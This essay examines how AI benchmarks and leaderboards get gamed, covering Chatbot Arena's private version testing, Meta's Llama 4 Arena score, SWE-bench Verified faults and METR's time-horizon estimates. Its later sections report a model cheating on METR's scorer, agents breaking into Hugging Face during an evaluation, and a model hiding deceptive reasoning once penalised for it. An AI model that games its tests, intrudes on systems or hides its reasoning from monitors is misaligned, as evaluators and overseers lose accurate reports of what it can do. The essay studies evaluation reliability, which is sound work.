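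Deliberate and unplanned gaming both predate language models, and they need different remedies. Kovařík and colleagues mention carmakers that programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and phones with software that speeds them up during common benchmarks. Rules and penalties can deter companies from this kind of gaming. In another case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgements of its success as the reward, and it learned to look as if it were grasping them. Nobody had planned this, so the only remedy was a better test.

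### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that has ranked language models by popular vote since 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors can ask anything, developers can't memorise a fixed set of questions.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

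*π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead only 52%. Several models can fall within a gap that users would hardly notice. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports other researchers' findings that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first, and that people can manipulate such rankings by voting strategically.

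The method can rank models that have never been compared directly if they have been compared with the same other models. But it assumes that a model's strength stays the same from one comparison to the next, and that the votes it receives are a fair sample.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under anonymous names, and that Arena published a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions this way and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

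The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of a company that tests job candidates, but it is harder to say by how much. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one simulation, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These results imply very different assumptions about how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about 65 points in the first simulation and about 27 in the second. Arena's operators objected in *Our Response* that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it would disappear as new votes came in.

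A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points. After 1,000 votes, the luckiest of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points. If the votes from the private test also count towards the public score, half of that 22-point gain remains after another 1,000 votes and a quarter after another 3,000.

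Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed, but a developer could still have published the higher score and moved up four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

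New votes won't remove the larger gap if visitors really prefer one version. Suppose the true scores of a developer's versions average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer finds and releases the best of ten. That version's true score will be about 1231 on average, so it should rank above a rival's only version at 1210. Arena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. Whether this is gaming depends on why visitors prefer the chosen version. Users benefit if it gives more useful answers, but if it only suits the habits of people who vote on Arena, other users may not.

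The software developer Simon Willison found Arena's reply disappointing because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score. He said the hidden scores would have helped the public judge how good each company was at building useful models. Arena also denied that it had favoured large companies or kept its policy secret. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

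Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of their own models less often than its rivals. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their conclusions, but Arena did not dispute that developers tested many versions in private.

### Who sees the questions and votes

Developers also learn from each contest what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated from each developer's share of contests that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%.

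Arena complained that an open-source share of 8.8% left out models such as Meta's Llama, and gave 40.9% as the share for all open models. The two categories of open models in the published audit add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about whether the distribution is fair. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

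Companies that run their own models receive every question Arena sends to them. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. In a sample of Arena questions sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different mixture of data. They tested the copies on 500 difficult questions from Arena. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of a similarly sized Llama model.

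| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting. Arena replied that a fixed set of questions marked by a language model doesn't represent votes by real visitors. Training on Arena conversations may also make a model better at open-ended questions in general, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect that. A test on open-ended questions from a different source would have been more informative.

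Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking even if nobody games it, because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating from a time when few people asked questions in Russian. In a simulation with four imaginary models, retiring one halfway through reordered the whole ranking.

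### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. People could download only a different version. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

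Visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, so new votes for it would not have closed the gap, which is too large to be due to luck. The high score was misleading because customers could not get the model that earned it. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but a reader could easily have missed the difference.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not neutral, since he was starting his own company and was critical of Meta's management. But the published contests independently confirm that the Arena score came from a special version.

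### What Arena changed

Arena has since made it much harder to repeat what Meta did. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model and publicly announce that the model will be available within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

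Arena has done less about private testing. After the audit, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, applies a similar label to every model that a developer tested anonymously before release, however many versions there were. But the policy now requires only "enough fresh votes" and no longer gives a number. Collecting new votes reduces the benefit of luck, but a developer can still search for the version that best suits Arena's voters.

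Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the scores of all private versions and limit their number, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the more recent rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions, and Arena still shares each company's results only with that company. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and usually gives every public model about the same chance of appearing, whereas in 2025 it showed models with high scores more often.

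Arena also corrects for biases in the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in May 2026 that in contests started from an ordinary conversation, visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

New measures can create new loopholes, however. In June 2026, Arena launched an agent leaderboard that uses signs of success in real work, such as whether users download the resulting files. One score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. Another measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, and gave no credit to agents whose commands never failed. Arena replaced both formulas that autumn. Nobody has shown that a developer exploited either,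 but training an agent to maximise them could have rewarded it for making small mistakes and fixing them.

### A coding benchmark with two opposite faults

A benchmark can have some flaws that raise scores and others that lower them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes faults in real software. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the standard test of coding ability for 18 months. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured that ability.

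One fault was that training data included some of the solutions. The tasks come from public software, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions word for word. Memorised solutions raise a model's score without making it better at programming. The developer may not be gaming the benchmark, because a company that trains on large amounts of public code may include the solutions by accident.

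The other fault was in the tests used to check solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. These tests lower the scores of models that solve the tasks honestly.

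Together, the two faults make high scores especially hard to interpret. If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most about 84%. A model that had memorised the reference solutions could score higher, because those solutions do pass. An honest solution may sometimes pass a faulty test by chance, so 84% is not a strict limit. But near the top of the ranking, an extra point could reflect memorisation instead of skill. Correcting both faults would require repairing the tests and removing the tasks that models have seen.

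### When a model cheats on the test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then have the agent attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people need. The agent's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

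In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some of its attempts. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | The model would have failed if it had not cheated |
| Left out | About 71 hours | It would have succeeded as often as in its honest attempts |
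| As success | Over 270 hours | Satisfying the scorer is as good as doing the task |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so this task is beyond the horizon, at it or within it, depending on how cheating is scored. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in them moves the horizon a long way.

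METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are unreliable. The lowest, 11.3 hours, is within that range but depends on the assumption that the model could not have honestly completed any of the tasks on which it cheated. It could be too low if the model sometimes cheated only because cheating was easier, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating would overstate the model's ability if it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it.

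Which figure is best depends partly on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs finished work should count cheating as failure, because a program that only satisfies the scorer is useless to her. Someone worried about what the model is capable of would need to know how many of those tasks it could have completed without cheating, which none of the three figures measures. Finding out would require closing the gaps in the tests and running them again.

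Agents may also look beyond the test for ways to raise their score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Keeping test items private

Private test items stop developers from training on the questions only if the people who hold them can be trusted. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two organisations kept this secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's result on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

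Branford and Kraft count this as gaming, but they present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and funding a test is not the same as cheating on it. The stronger criticism is that outsiders had to trust the result without knowing about the conflict of interest. A written agreement and prompt disclosure would have taken little effort.

A developer can also see private questions when an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's own servers. Evaluators can prevent this by running the model themselves, but the developer must then hand over a model it may want to keep secret. Keeping questions private also makes their faults harder to find, because outsiders cannot read them. OpenAI could identify the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to them.

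### Replacing the items every day

Another defence is to use items that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Zhang and colleagues do this for tools that review code and suggest changes. Every day they collect new examples from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They count a suggestion as useful if the programmer changes the code accordingly. They have judged more than 500,000 reviews this way and report results for 18 tools.

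A company can adapt its tool to the score even though it can't memorise code that nobody has written yet. One measure, precision, is the share of a tool's suggestions that programmers act on. Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions, and the programmer fixes eight problems, four of them by acting on a suggestion. The tool has a precision of 40% and found 50% of the problems. If it had made only its safest suggestion, its precision would have been 100%, but it would have found only 12.5% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use F₁, which combines the two rates and falls from 0.44 to 0.22 when the tool makes only one suggestion.

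Less evidence supports the measure that is harder to game. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with a fixed set of 50 code changes in which experts had marked the problems. The two methods ranked 11 tools similarly by precision, with a correlation of 0.69, but did not agree on F₁. Part of the difficulty is that programmers may ignore a good suggestion because they have other priorities, and may act on easy suggestions more often than on important ones.

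Continuous collection also produces noisy data. Programmers showed no activity after more than half of the reviews, so the researchers' usual method keeps only 41% of the data. New code is also sometimes reviewed by an old version of a tool. For Qodo, 66% of the data came from an outdated version that scored 13 percentage points lower than its replacement.

### Reading transcripts and inviting outsiders

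An evaluator can read the record of an agent's actions and discard successes it got by cheating. This is the only one of these defences that can catch a cheat the test's designer did not foresee. But reading the records takes a lot of time, and Zhong and colleagues found that automatic monitors miss many cases on realistic software tasks. Even an evaluator who caught every cheat would still have METR's problem of how to count those attempts.

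Transcripts may also become less useful if developers train models to produce clean ones. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept misbehaving. Developers who want transcripts to stay informative therefore have a reason to use them for evaluation and not as a training reward.

Outside evaluators can find problems that neither a developer nor a leaderboard has any reason to publicise, but they depend on access. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so anyone can recalculate the public scores, but not the scores of private versions. Singh and colleagues had to identify the anonymous models from a sample of contests, and they never saw those models' scores. For their own test they submitted only two identical copies, because every contest took up visitors' time.

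Independent evaluators who know the field well are also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues note that every company that publishes a code review benchmark ranks first on it. Their own benchmark is a joint project that includes employees of Greptile and Augment, which make code review tools. They have published their code, their prompts and a sample of the data so that other people can check the results, but the conflict of interest remains.

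### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. The participants generally distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one estimated that these accounted for 90% of their use. All of them preferred rankings based on human votes, like Arena's, to fixed benchmarks.

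The researchers recruited only eight people, through one university department and participants' contacts. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so their distrust may have been partly a reaction to the examples the interviewer showed them. The study therefore can't show how common this attitude is.

It does suggest why a ranking can remain influential after people learn of its faults. Researchers who studied language felt pressure to compare their work with the highest-ranked models, even if they doubted the ranking. Those who worked on privacy, computer systems or the design of software for users reported no such pressure. A colleague's recommendation may also depend on the leaderboards, if the colleague chose the model because it ranked highly. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show the cost of using each model more than anything else.
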